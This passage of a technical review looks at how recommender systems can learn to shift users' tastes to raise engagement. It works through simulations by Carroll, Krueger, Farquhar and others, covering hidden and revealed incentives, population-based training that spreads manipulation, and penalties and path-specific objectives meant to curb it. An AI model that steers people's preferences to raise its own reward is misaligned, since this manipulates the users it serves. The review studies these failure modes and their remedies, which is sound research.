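If a recommender moves a user from 130° to 270° and then shows them an item at 270°, the present user grades it 1. The initial user, 140° away from the item, gives it −0.77, and the natural user, at 80°, gives it −0.98, for a total of −0.75. If the user is still at 130° and the item is too, the present and initial users each give it 1 and the natural user gives it 0.64, for a total of 2.64. A recommender that counts all three grades therefore has little to gain from moving users to 270°, however predictable they are there.

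Training with the penalty changed the result substantially. The table gives the total scores over a session. Its last row is the sum that the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise.

| Items scored by | Myopic | RL | Penalised myopic | Penalised RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
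| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalised RL recommender kept its users' preferences much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the level for the unpenalised myopic recommender. A company that trained its recommender to raise engagement would notice a drop of that size. The penalised myopic recommender, however, got more engagement than the unpenalised one. A recommender that optimises only for the current step can evidently leave users with tastes that reduce engagement later, and in this case the penalty happened to correct some of that.

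Users' preferences changed somewhat under the penalised RL policy. Oddly, its items still suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than the preferences they had when they chose the items (5.28).

D also doesn't measure how far preferences have moved, because it compares only the grades they give to items. Suppose a recommender moves someone from 130° to 270° but shows them only items at 200°, halfway between. The old and new preferences are both 70° from those items and give them the same grade, 0.34, so the penalty for departing from the initial preference is zero even though the user's taste has moved 140°. This recommender would gain little engagement from the change, so it would have little reason to make it. But a designer who used D to check whether a finished policy changes people could miss a large change.

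### Does either baseline show that a shift is bad?

Nothing in the simulation makes 270° a bad place for users to end up. Carroll and colleagues ask what one would think if the circle were a political axis, in which case a recommender that herds everyone to one point could easily seem troubling. If the circle represented musical taste, and 270° were a kind of music that people had to hear several times before they enjoyed it, the same behaviour might look like good service. Carroll and colleagues say that reaching 270° is not necessarily desirable, because engagement is not the same as value. They call for investigating large departures from the safe shifts, rather than labelling every departure as harmful.

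Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* which of a person's successive selves a system should serve. The paper extends the Markov decision process so that the person's way of evaluating outcomes can change, and the system's actions can influence that change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Initially, Bob gives the system doing nothing 10 points a step and being shown conspiracy theories −100. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives being shown them 100 points a step and the system doing nothing −100.

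An RL recommender scores each step by the user's engagement at that step, which the paper calls real-time reward. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30 points. Showing him conspiracies earns −100, then 100, then 100, for a total of 100. Its total overtakes that of leaving him alone at the third step, as showing topic B came out ahead after seven steps in the two-topic example. The paper also proves a general result for systems in which a person's evaluations can change once and cannot change back. If the average real-time reward possible after the change is higher than any possible without it, every best policy that plans over a long enough period will cause the change.

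If the system judges everything by Bob's initial evaluations, it avoids this outcome because it leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he joins, under the same rule the system would keep him one, and bring him back if he ever lost interest. His initial preference is used as the standard only because it came first. On the circle, a user who arrived at 270° after years on another platform would have 270° as their baseline, and a move away from it would be treated as suspicious and penalized.

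A system that uses a person's initial preferences as its standard can still change those preferences. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. A system that served his initial preference would encourage him to write, and his preference would change once he became a poet. The system would keep encouraging him while he was miserable, because his original self would have approved.

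The natural shift baseline deals with some of these problems because it allows people to change. The 2024 paper lists the earlier penalty among methods similar to this baseline, and finds two weaknesses in the approach. A system that takes natural change as its standard doesn't try to help people become better than they would have been without the system. It may also still influence them, because it does whatever the natural version of the person would have wanted, which in Derek's case is to become a poet.

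It is also unclear how natural a random feed is. The simulated catalogue contains equal amounts of everything, so a random selection favours no particular taste. On a real platform, a random selection would reflect what people upload, and creators often upload what earlier recommenders rewarded. Those incentives would therefore still influence someone who saw only random videos. The 2024 paper acknowledges that it is hard to define what doing nothing would mean for a working system, and recommends more caution with systems where this is hardest to define.

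The paper's most general objection applies to any baseline that a designer might compute. It sets the story of Bob beside that of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can urge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. If it does, she becomes energetic and is glad that it did, even for times when she is tired. The numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the ways in which one state leads to another. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to urge Diana on. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. (Some would say that Diana should be left alone too, in which case the rule has nothing to get wrong.)

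One could instead require a policy to be "unambiguously desirable", which Carroll, Foote and colleagues define as at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. For Bob and Diana, only doing nothing passes this test, because in each story the unchanged person objects to any interference.

The test would be just as strict on the circle. For a fixed preference u, a policy's total score is the sum of xᵀu over the items chosen, so anything that raises the total for u lowers it by the same amount for the opposite preference. Because users choose their next preferences partly at random, any of the 36 directions could turn up. A policy would therefore pass only if the items its users chose pointed, on average, in the same direction as the items they would have chosen from a random feed, which rules out almost everything a recommender is for. After comparing eight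 possible objectives, the 2024 paper concludes that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical, and that designers will have to make some judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

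## Tastes that drift even when the recommender does not plan ahead

Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender could not gain reward by changing its users' tastes, yet it still moved them some way towards 270°. A recommender can change people's tastes because doing so brings it more reward, or as a side effect. Someone who sees only that tastes have moved and accuracy has risen cannot tell which has happened.

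A simulated news service makes it easier to separate the two. Krueger and colleagues built it for their 2020 paper, and Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt reused it two years later in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Its recommender learns only to predict which article a reader will click on, and is not an RL agent.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. Their example is a news service on which some readers are easier to predict than others. Driving away the unpredictable readers would make the recommender more accurate, so the incentive to do so is present. But if training adjusts the recommender only in response to its latest prediction error, it doesn't account for how recommendations affect who comes back, so the incentive is not revealed. If a different training method revealed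 the incentive, the recommender might still not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away.

Designers can remove a system's incentive to influence users, or they can hide it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes removal as changing the task so that influence no longer improves measured performance, for instance by heavily penalising influence. To hide the incentive, designers train the system as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of the user's state. Influence would still improve performance in the real world, so a later change to the training method may reveal the incentive, even if the performance measure stays the same.

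A learner that ignores an incentive may simply be too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore wrote what they call unit tests, which are problems so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive revealed to it. In one of them, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It cannot observe that move, but its reward depends on it:

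| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next reward by 1. Over many steps, constant cooperation averages 0 per step and constant defection averages −0.5. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 should defect, so cooperation counts as failure here because it means the agent has responded to an incentive its designers meant to hide.

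With γ = 0, a basic RL method passed the test, but Q-learning sometimes failed. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning learned to cooperate most of the time, and the cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only when the agent started with one invented memory of defecting twice in a row and with cooperation as its previous move. Without that kind of start, it always learned to defect.

The failure occurs because the agent's value estimates reflect correlation rather than cause. The agent estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards it received when taking that action. Because it usually repeats its previous move, most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, while most of its defections follow defection and earn −0.5. The averages therefore include the effect of the previous move in the estimated value of the current one. As a result, setting γ to zero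 does not guarantee that a learner will behave myopically.

### Selecting the best of twenty learners

The more important failures came from population-based training, a form of meta-learning (using one learning process to improve another). Several learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals the program replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. The full method also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

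In the prisoner's dilemma test, each learner's own training pushes it towards defection. But the program ranks learners by their reward at the last step of the interval, when those that have been cooperating are likely to do better than those that have been defecting. Copying then spreads cooperation through the population. Krueger and colleagues found more failures with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an exceptional cooperator, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of copying.

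Choosing between recommenders can reward influence on users' tastes even when the training of each recommender does not. This can happen when a company runs several versions, each trained only on immediate clicks, and keeps whichever has the best figures at the end of the month.

### The simulated news service

The news simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type x has a loyalty g(x), which determines how often such users visit, and an interest W(x, y) in each article type y. One user arrives at each step, and the recommender chooses which type of article to put in the top position. The user then clicks on an article. The probabilities are

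P(user type x arrives) ∝ exp(g(x))

P(user type x clicks on article type y) ∝ exp(W(x, y))

The recommender is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It takes the user's type and predicts the probability that the user will click on each type of article. It picks the top article at random according to those probabilities, observes the click, and adjusts its weights to predict that click better. It has no discount factor and accumulates no reward over time. Under these formulas, the top article does not affect the current click, so a recommendation can influence only later visits.

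It does so through two rules:

g(x) ← g(x) + α₁ · W(x, top article)

W(x, top article) ← W(x, top article) + α₂

Here α₁ = 0.03 and α₂ = 0.003. After each change, the program rescales the type's ten interests so that their squares add up to 1.

Under the first rule, users become more loyal if the top article interests them, and less loyal if their interest in it is negative. If one type of user makes a hundred visits with an interest of 0.5 in the top article each time, its loyalty rises by 1.5. If the loyalty of the other nine types stays at 0, that type grows from a tenth of all visitors to a third. It then visits more often and has more chances to become even more loyal. Krueger and colleagues found that a single type usually took over the user base within a few hundred steps.

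The second rule raises users' interest in whatever they see at the top, whether or not they click on it. A type that starts out equally interested in all ten topics has an interest of about 0.32 in each. If the recommender always shows it the same topic, its interest in that topic reaches 0.9 after roughly 380 showings. By then, the rescaling has reduced each of its other interests to about 0.15, so its tastes are much narrower.

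Krueger and colleagues based the first rule on self-selection, people's tendency to seek out what suits them. They based the second on the illusory truth effect, which makes people more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. The researchers assume that people who find fake news more credible will also be more interested in it. They call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality.

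The two rules produce two kinds of auto-induced distributional shift. A change in who visits is a covariate shift, and a change in what a given type of user likes is a concept shift. Neither is bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm for drivers, which changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts.

### More drift with selection

The simulation is built so that interests and the user base shift however the recommender learns. Krueger and colleagues tested whether population-based training would make them shift more. They ran 20 trials with it and 20 without, using the same random seeds. Each trial had 20 learners, each with its own copy of the simulated readers. In the trials with population-based training, the program replaced the four least accurate learners with copies of the four most accurate every ten steps, but did not alter their settings.

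Population-based training raised accuracy faster and made both the user base and users' interests change faster. By the end, interests had also changed more. A more accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often, which strengthens those interests under the second rule, so anything that speeds up learning will speed up drift. These results alone therefore do not show that selection revealed an incentive.

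Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods at equal levels of accuracy. Below about 60%, population-based training produced less shift than ordinary training. Above 60% it produced more, which they take as a sign that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up the incentive. The comparison is useful but not clean, because accuracy is partly a result of drift: users with one dominant interest are easier to predict. The result also requires loyalty to change faster than interests. (The 60% figure is hard to square with the published formula for clicks, under which even a user with a single interest would choose that topic less than a quarter of the time. The program presumably computed clicks or accuracy in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues describe the interest itself as the probability of a click, which allows much higher figures.)

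### Why swapping users did not help

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping. The program keeps as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and moves every learner to the next copy at each step. A learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so its own score does not improve and selection does not favour it. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level without meta-learning. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation.

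In the news simulation, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the simulation, had no noticeable effect on the speed or extent of the shift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies diverge. For example, after a while one has mostly sports fans and another mostly readers of celebrity news, and the best recommendations for one may be poor for the other. The result was not caused by learners returning too soon to users they had influenced, since with 20 copies and a round of selection every ten steps, no learner saw the same copy twice between rounds.

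The rerun by Farquhar and colleagues suggests that swapping can even increase drift. Moving between copies slowed the recommenders' learning, and users' interests changed less at first. But the variety kept the recommenders from fitting too closely to one set of users. They became more accurate and eventually caused more drift than they would have without swapping.

### Scoring recommendations as if tastes had not responded

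Farquhar and colleagues tried to hide the incentive more directly. They divided the world into a part that a system may use freely and a "delicate" part that designers don't want it to use as a means to an end. A state is delicate if it is hard to say what it ought to be and deliberate interference could easily do harm. In the news simulation, they treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since a news service may reasonably try to win loyal readers by serving them well.

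A path-specific objective scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part of the world did not respond to it. For a recommender, the designer first works out how a user's preferences would have developed under some default behaviour. The program then computes the reward the recommendation would bring from a user with those preferences, and uses it in place of the reward from the real, influenced user.

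Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with an agent that can reach an ice cream by a long path for a reward of 1, or by a short path for 10. A person beside a river blocks the short path, and the agent can push them in. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective values every plan as though the person stayed where they were, so the short path is worth nothing and it takes the long one. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent uses the short path.

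The penalty in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiment gives a recommender an incentive to keep users close to a baseline. A path-specific objective gives it no incentive either to change people's tastes or to preserve them, so if someone takes up chess because of a friend, the recommender can start showing them chess.

A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives an example closer to a real feed. A website chooses five posts, each linking to the next, and a visitor who doesn't click on a post leaves. The visitor clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but after reading it they click on every later panda post. Five cat posts earn 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts earn 2. A recommender that ignores its influence on the visitor assumes that each panda post will get a click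 with probability 0.4, so it expects only 0.66 clicks from all five and shows cats.

Farquhar and colleagues tested three choices of default behaviour in the news simulation. One kept users' interests at their starting values. Another assumed that each type of user would come to like its favourite topic slightly more at every step. The third simulated how interests would have changed under a recommender that picked topics at random. In each case, the program used these hypothetical interests to score the recommenders and decide which to copy. The recommenders still learned from the simulated users' actual clicks, but they could no longer be copied into the next round for having changed those users' interests.

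Over 100 random seeds, all three versions changed users' interests less than ordinary population-based training did. The random-recommender version did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, and loyalty shifted as much as before, as intended. The extra computation lengthened training by less than 15%.

This would be harder on a real platform. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the required score without further assumptions, because the score describes a user who sees a series of posts but has the preferences of someone who did not see them, and no real user can be both. A simulation can compute the score directly, but a company would need a model of its users that it trusted to estimate the history it could not observe.

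### Influence without an incentive

Interests continued to drift under all three versions. They drifted even when the recommender chose topics at random, because users always become more interested in what they see. A random recommender shows every topic equally often, so under the second rule it makes a user's interests more even, while an accurate recommender strengthens the interests that are already strongest. The experiment measured drift by the angle between a user's initial and current interests, which does not distinguish between these two kinds of change.

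Farquhar and colleagues call a state "stable" if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. If a delicate state is stable, hiding the incentive to change it makes a system safe, because the system is not rewarded for finding the actions that would harm it. Users' interests in the news simulation are not stable, because any recommendation changes them.

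Whether real preferences are stable is an empirical question, and one example of accidental harm is enough to show that they are not. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and already face influences from many directions. But they also describe how this stability could fail. Suppose the posts a person finds most interesting, given their present views, would also radicalise them. A recommender that simply looks for interesting posts will then radicalise that person, even though it gains nothing from the change.

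Armstrong and Gorman found a further difficulty when a system has to learn what an uninfluenced person would do. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace. The player loses, wrongly concludes that the mace is better than a cheaper sword, and buys one. To prevent this, the designer sets the matching system to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed. But players who watch a mace in action also learn how to use it. This knowledge and the inflated opinion always appear together in the data, so the system may attribute the purchases to the knowledge, which it is allowed to influence, and keep matching new players with mace-carriers as before.

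Armstrong and Gorman were criticising a proposal in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), which had itself warned that an incentive to control one variable can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another. In reply, one of the paper's researchers agreed that a system without a control incentive may still influence people as a side effect. To make the distinction clearer, the researchers changed their term to "instrumental control incentive", which Everitt and colleagues use in *Agent Incentives*. The response was that "side effect" understates the danger, because the system can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

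Carroll and colleagues (2024) define incentives broadly enough to include side effects. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective changes how people's evaluations develop, compared with a system that does nothing, even if the influence isn't what earns the reward. They cite the drift in the news simulation as a reason for this broader definition, since an influence-blind recommender still changed its users in that simulation.

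### Telling steering from side effects

One way to analyse a recommender's success is to ask how well it would have done with the users it started with. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of predictions that affect what they predict, split a model's error into two parts. Written for accuracy instead of error, the split is

accuracy on present users = accuracy on original users + (accuracy on present users − accuracy on original users)

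They call it learning when a recommender gets better at predicting users as they were, and steering when its accuracy improves because the users have changed. Suppose a recommender predicts 70% of its users' clicks today, but the same recommender would have predicted only 45% of those people's clicks a year ago. The change in its users then accounts for 25 percentage points of its accuracy. *Performative Power* (2022) makes the same distinction, and points out that a firm which optimises overall accuracy can choose to steer people towards more predictable behaviour. The version of the path-specific objective that holds interests at their starting values selects recommenders only by how well they predict users with those interests.

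The split measures how much the change in users helped, but not whether the learner changed them for that reason. Ordinary retraining can change users without any such aim. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model "performatively stable" if no other model would better fit the data produced by its own use. A company that repeatedly retrains its model on fresh data will approach such a point if people respond weakly enough to the model and the error measure satisfies certain mathematical conditions. The company's data would then show no better model, although a different model might predict better because it would influence users differently.

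A recommender may also score better with its existing users than it would with new ones. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how far results from an app's existing users carry over to potential users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users come to behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The researchers also find that, in general, the more a model's predictions change the world, the less the model can learn from it.

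To find out whether a recommender has learned to steer users' tastes, a researcher has to compare it with one whose training does not reward steering. A random recommender shows how much simulated users' tastes change when nothing is optimised. But it is a weak comparison for an accurate recommender, which will show some topics more often than others even if its training does not reward changing tastes.

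A myopic recommender, like the one in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiment, is a better match. But the prisoner's dilemma test shows that γ = 0 does not always produce myopic behaviour, and even a truly myopic recommender can have an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives clickbait as an example. Clickbait gets a click now but damages users' trust in the platform later, so a recommender that planned further ahead would avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon may also give the recommender an incentive to encourage addictive habits, which a myopic recommender could not plan to do.

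The closest comparison is with an influence-blind learner, which trains in the same way but is not rewarded for changes in its users. Farquhar and colleagues make this comparison in the news simulation, where the path-specific recommenders are the influence-blind learners. The difference in drift between their ordinary and path-specific recommenders is the best available estimate of how much drift came from selecting learners that had made their users more predictable. The drift that remained under the path-specific objectives had other causes.

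Kasirzadeh and Evans needed such a comparison less, because their recommender got fewer clicks than it could have while it polarised its users. The recommender in the news simulation never faces this trade-off, because the articles it predicts people will click on are also the ones that strengthen their existing interests. Its choices at any one step therefore look the same whether or not selection has favoured it for changing its users.

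## How the assumed rule for changing tastes decides the result

Krueger and colleagues assumed that people come to like whatever they see, so users' interests in their simulated news service drifted even when the recommender picked topics at random. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that partisans react against posts from the other side, and Carroll and colleagues assumed that users adopt tastes the feed can satisfy. Each assumption is a guess about how tastes change, and other guesses are just as easy to program. Under some of those other guesses, a recommender that plans ahead has no reason to change anyone's tastes, and under at least one, it keeps people more interested than a recommender that doesn't plan ahead.

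The table compares six rules. Its last column gives the behaviour that should produce the most engagement over a long session, which a well-trained RL recommender would tend to learn.

| Assumed rule | Effect of seeing an item | What pays in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | None | Find the best match and keep showing it |
| Mere exposure | The user likes it more | Repeat items that people can come to like very strongly |
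| Backlash | The user moves further from an item they oppose | Provoke the user first, if stronger views bring more clicks |
| Surprise | The user likes it more if it beats expectations, less if it falls short | Keep expectations low enough to beat |
| Return to a baseline | None that lasts | Serve the user's current taste |
| Boredom | The user likes it less for a while | Rotate items so that interest recovers |

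Fixed tastes are the control for the other five, since a recommender has nothing to gain from trying to change them.

### Growing to like what one is shown

Psychologists call people's tendency to like familiar things the mere-exposure effect. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned this and two other effects into rules for simulated users. Their rule for mere exposure is

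πₜ₊₁ − πₜ = γ(vₜ − πₜ)

Here πₜ is a list of numbers that describes the user's taste at step t, and vₜ describes in the same terms the item shown. The taste moves a fraction γ of the distance to the item, where γ is between 0 and 1 (it is not the discount factor, which has the same symbol). The user's rating of an item is the inner product of π and v, plus noise. The taste moves towards the item even if the rating was low.

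Under this rule, whether a recommender gains by changing a user's taste depends on the catalogue. Suppose the first number stands for cooking and the second for football, and a user has the taste (1, 0). A cooking video, (1, 0), gets a rating of 1 every time and leaves the user's taste unchanged. With γ = 0.1, seven showings in a row of a stronger football video, (0, 2), get ratings of 0, 0.40, 0.76, 1.08, 1.38, 1.64 and 1.87. These add up to slightly more than the 7 points from cooking, and later ratings approach 4. A recommender that plans seven or more steps ahead should therefore shift this user's taste to football, while a myopic one never will. If the football video were only as strong as the cooking video, at (0, 1), its rating could never exceed 1, so the recommender would have no reason to show it.

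Curmei and colleagues simulated users with recommenders that chose among 1,000 items by simple methods, without training to plan ahead, and plotted where the users' tastes went. With random items, tastes ended up scattered around the origin, which represents no strong preference for anything. A greedy recommender, which always shows the item with the highest predicted rating, settled on one item and drew the user's taste to it. Softmax selection, which usually picks highly rated items but sometimes picks others, kept users moving around the whole range of tastes. The same patterns appeared when the recommender had direct access to the user's taste, so they came from the assumed rule for changing tastes and not from errors in estimating preferences.

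The researchers then designed a recommender to exploit this movement. It works like softmax selection, but shows only items in the direction in which the user's taste has just moved, so the taste keeps moving. Under mere exposure it beats ordinary softmax selection on both engagement and variety, but with fixed tastes it gives a worse trade-off between them, since ordinary softmax selection is provably the best possible in that case. A company that judged the two recommenders by engagement and variety under mere exposure would choose the one designed to change users' tastes, and the variety would come from moving those tastes in circles.

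### Likes and dislikes that reinforce themselves

Mere exposure draws people even to things they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume instead that people move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. In the notation used above, the new taste is

π + η(πᵀv)v

rescaled to length 1. The inner product πᵀv is the user's rating, so the taste moves further after a strong reaction than after a weak one, and moves away from the item if the rating is negative. The number η sets how impressionable the user is. Items also have length 1, so the rating depends only on the angle between taste and item, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

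Their proof implies that if a recommender shows the same item over and over, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between the user's taste and the item by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 80° away from an item, and so barely likes it, is 65° away after ten showings, 40° after twenty and 18° after thirty. Compared with a perfect rating of 1 at every step, the recommender loses at most about 13 points in total, however long the user stays. If it had started with an item only 30° away, it would have lost less than one point.

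Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising ratings is almost trivial for such users. The recommender only has to find an item that the user mildly likes and repeat it. A recommender with a long horizon also has little reason to steer users towards any particular item, since every item earns nearly 1 in the end and the one nearest to the user's taste gets there most easily. Tastes still change. If each user sees only the item closest to their taste, everyone near that item ends up with the same taste, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

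Because high ratings are so easy to get, Dean and Morgenstern argue that recommenders should instead aim to give people things they enjoy without swaying them. They score a recommender by how closely the user's current taste matches their initial one. Always showing the nearest item scores badly because the user drifts towards it and stays there, and the loss grows in proportion to session length. A random mixture of items does better. Suppose one item lies 30° to one side of a user's taste and another lies 20° to the other side. If the recommender shows the first 43% of the time and the second 57%, their pulls cancel on average.

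With suitable mixtures, the total loss grows only with the logarithm of the session length. The proof requires items on different sides of the user and users who become less impressionable over time. If users stay equally impressionable, later recommendations shift their taste as much as early ones. The recommender must also know the initial taste or work it out from reactions that are themselves changing it. The goal also protects whatever taste the user arrived with, which is a weakness in cases like that of Bob the conspiracy theorist.

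Even a random feed can polarise users like these. Dean and Morgenstern cite an earlier result that, under the same rule, a population shown the same randomly chosen items almost surely splits between two opposite poles in the long run. Carroll and colleagues' baseline for natural shift uses random slates, so this polarisation would count as natural.

Rescaling keeps these tastes at length 1. Without such a limit, interest can grow forever. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied when a user's interests move without limit away from their starting point. In their simplest case, each time an item is shown, the user's interest in it changes by k times its current value. Interest settles if k is between −2 and 0 and grows exponentially if k is positive. With k = 0.05, it doubles about every fourteen showings. The idealised recommender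 that earned the most engagement in the long run also drove interests to extremes fastest. Exploring less familiar items and adding new ones to the catalogue slowed the process.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas a real recommender uses a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. They modelled a recommender that does this and proved that its estimate of how strongly a user feels increases at every step. This result depends heavily on how they modelled the user. In their model, a user who probably likes an item is always slightly more likely to like it than the recommender predicts. When the recommender raises its prediction to correct the error, the user's liking also rises, so it always stays above the prediction.

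Curmei and colleagues reject both models. They argue that unlimited interest in one kind of content is not a believable prediction, and that the later model may get the causes wrong because the recommender's estimate directly changes what the user wants. They prove that tastes stay bounded under all three of their rules. They also criticise Carroll and colleagues for borrowing a theory of chosen preferences from economics without discussing whether people choose their tastes that way when they use a recommender.

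### Surprise, adaptation and boredom

For their second rule, Curmei and colleagues drew on operant conditioning, the tendency to repeat behaviour that has brought rewards and avoid behaviour that has brought punishments. Users compare each item with a weighted average of their past ratings, in which recent ratings count for more. If an item is better than this average, their taste moves towards it. If it is worse, their taste moves towards its opposite. The size of the surprise sets the size of the change. (The published formula subtracts the new rating from the average, which would reverse these effects, but the paper's text and simulations follow the version given here.)

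The greedy recommender did badly with these users. It began with an item that they liked more than expected, so their liking grew and the recommender showed the item again. Their expectations rose until the item could no longer exceed them. A small random disappointment then weakened their taste for the item, which made the next rating fall further short, and this repeated until they had almost no preferences left. Eventually their expectations fell so low that another item exceeded them, and the cycle began again. Softmax selection produced milder versions of the same swings.

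A recommender that planned ahead would have an incentive to prevent the collapse, perhaps by mixing in weaker items to keep expectations low. This would still be manipulation, but of a different kind from moving a user to a profitable taste and keeping them there. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such swings in the psychological literature, and say the pattern may indicate a weakness in their formula.

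Their third rule represents hedonic adaptation, the return of happiness to its usual level after good or bad events:

πₜ₊₁ − πₜ = γ(π̄ − πₜ)

where π̄ is a fixed baseline taste. Recommendations do not appear in the formula, so a recommender cannot influence the user at all. The rule becomes more interesting in combination with mere exposure. If the recommender keeps showing one item, the taste settles at a point between the item and the baseline, and its position depends on the relative strength of the two effects.

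In the football example, suppose the user's baseline is their original taste for cooking. If exposure and the return to the baseline are equally strong, the user ends up halfway, and each football video earns 2, twice as much as a cooking video. Changing the user earns less than showing cooking videos only if the return to the baseline is more than three times as strong as the effect of exposure. In the simulations by Curmei and colleagues, the return was weak, and it limited how far tastes moved but did not stop them from changing.

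The incentive reverses if users get bored of what they are shown. Suppose again that a user starts with a 0.5 chance of clicking on topic A and a 0.2 chance of clicking on topic B. This time, each showing of a topic lowers its chance by 0.1, and each step without it restores 0.1, up to its starting value. A myopic recommender shows A three times, after which the user is equally likely to click on either topic. From then on it averages between 0.2 and 0.25 clicks per step, depending on how it breaks ties. A recommender that alternates the topics averages 0.35. It gives up 0.2 of a click each time it shows B, much as a manipulative recommender gives up clicks early on, but here doing so keeps the user interested in A.

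### Changing the numbers

Even if a researcher has the right rule, the result can depend on the numbers used in it. The table uses the original two-topic example, in which A's click probability stays at 0.5 and B's starts at 0.2, and varies how fast B's rises and how high it can go. The first row is the version already worked through.

| Increase per showing | Maximum for B | Steps for B to catch up with A | Discount factor above which B is worth more |
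|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.805 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 16 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 31 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Never | None |

With an increase of 0.02 instead of 0.1, tastes change a fifth as fast, and the recommender needs 31 steps to break even instead of 7. Always showing B also falls as much as 2.4 clicks behind before it begins to recover, compared with at most 0.6, so a learner that works by trial and error is more likely to abandon the strategy before it gets ahead. In the last row, people can come to like B only somewhat less than they already like A, so changing their tastes is never worthwhile, however long the recommender runs.

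A similar check on the polarisation experiment uses the strong left user, who at first clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on right-wing posts with probability 0.1. Suppose the recommender knows who the user is, shows k right-wing posts, and fills the rest of the 30 steps with left-wing posts. If each right-wing post multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by p, then, ignoring discounting, the expected number of clicks is

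0.1k + 0.4(30 − k)pᵏ

as long as the click probability stays below the cap of 0.75. Showing only left-wing posts earns 12.

| Polarisation factor p | Best number of right-wing posts | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 1.03 | 4 | 12.1 |
| 1.04 | 9 | 12.9 |
| 1.055 | 11 | 14.8 |
| 1.10 | 7 | 18.0 |

Polarising a user increases total clicks only if the factor p exceeds about 1.026. The first right-wing post loses 0.3 of a click and adds 0.4(p − 1) of a click to each of the 29 posts that follow, so the threshold is 1 + 0.75/29. The average factor in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment, 1.055, is well above that. With a factor of 1.02, opposing posts would still polarise people, but even a recommender with perfect information about its user would get fewer clicks by showing them.

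The threshold also depends on how many posts the recommender has left to show. If it has already spent eight posts identifying the user, p must exceed about 1.036. If it already knows the user and the session lasts 300 posts, p only needs to exceed 1.0025. A very weak effect on people could therefore be worth exploiting on a platform they use for years, provided that the effect lasts that long without wearing off between visits.

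The cap also affects the result. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it arbitrary, and chose it so that no user would click on everything from their own side. If the cap were 0.5 instead of 0.75, polarising this user could add at most 1.3 clicks, down from 2.8.

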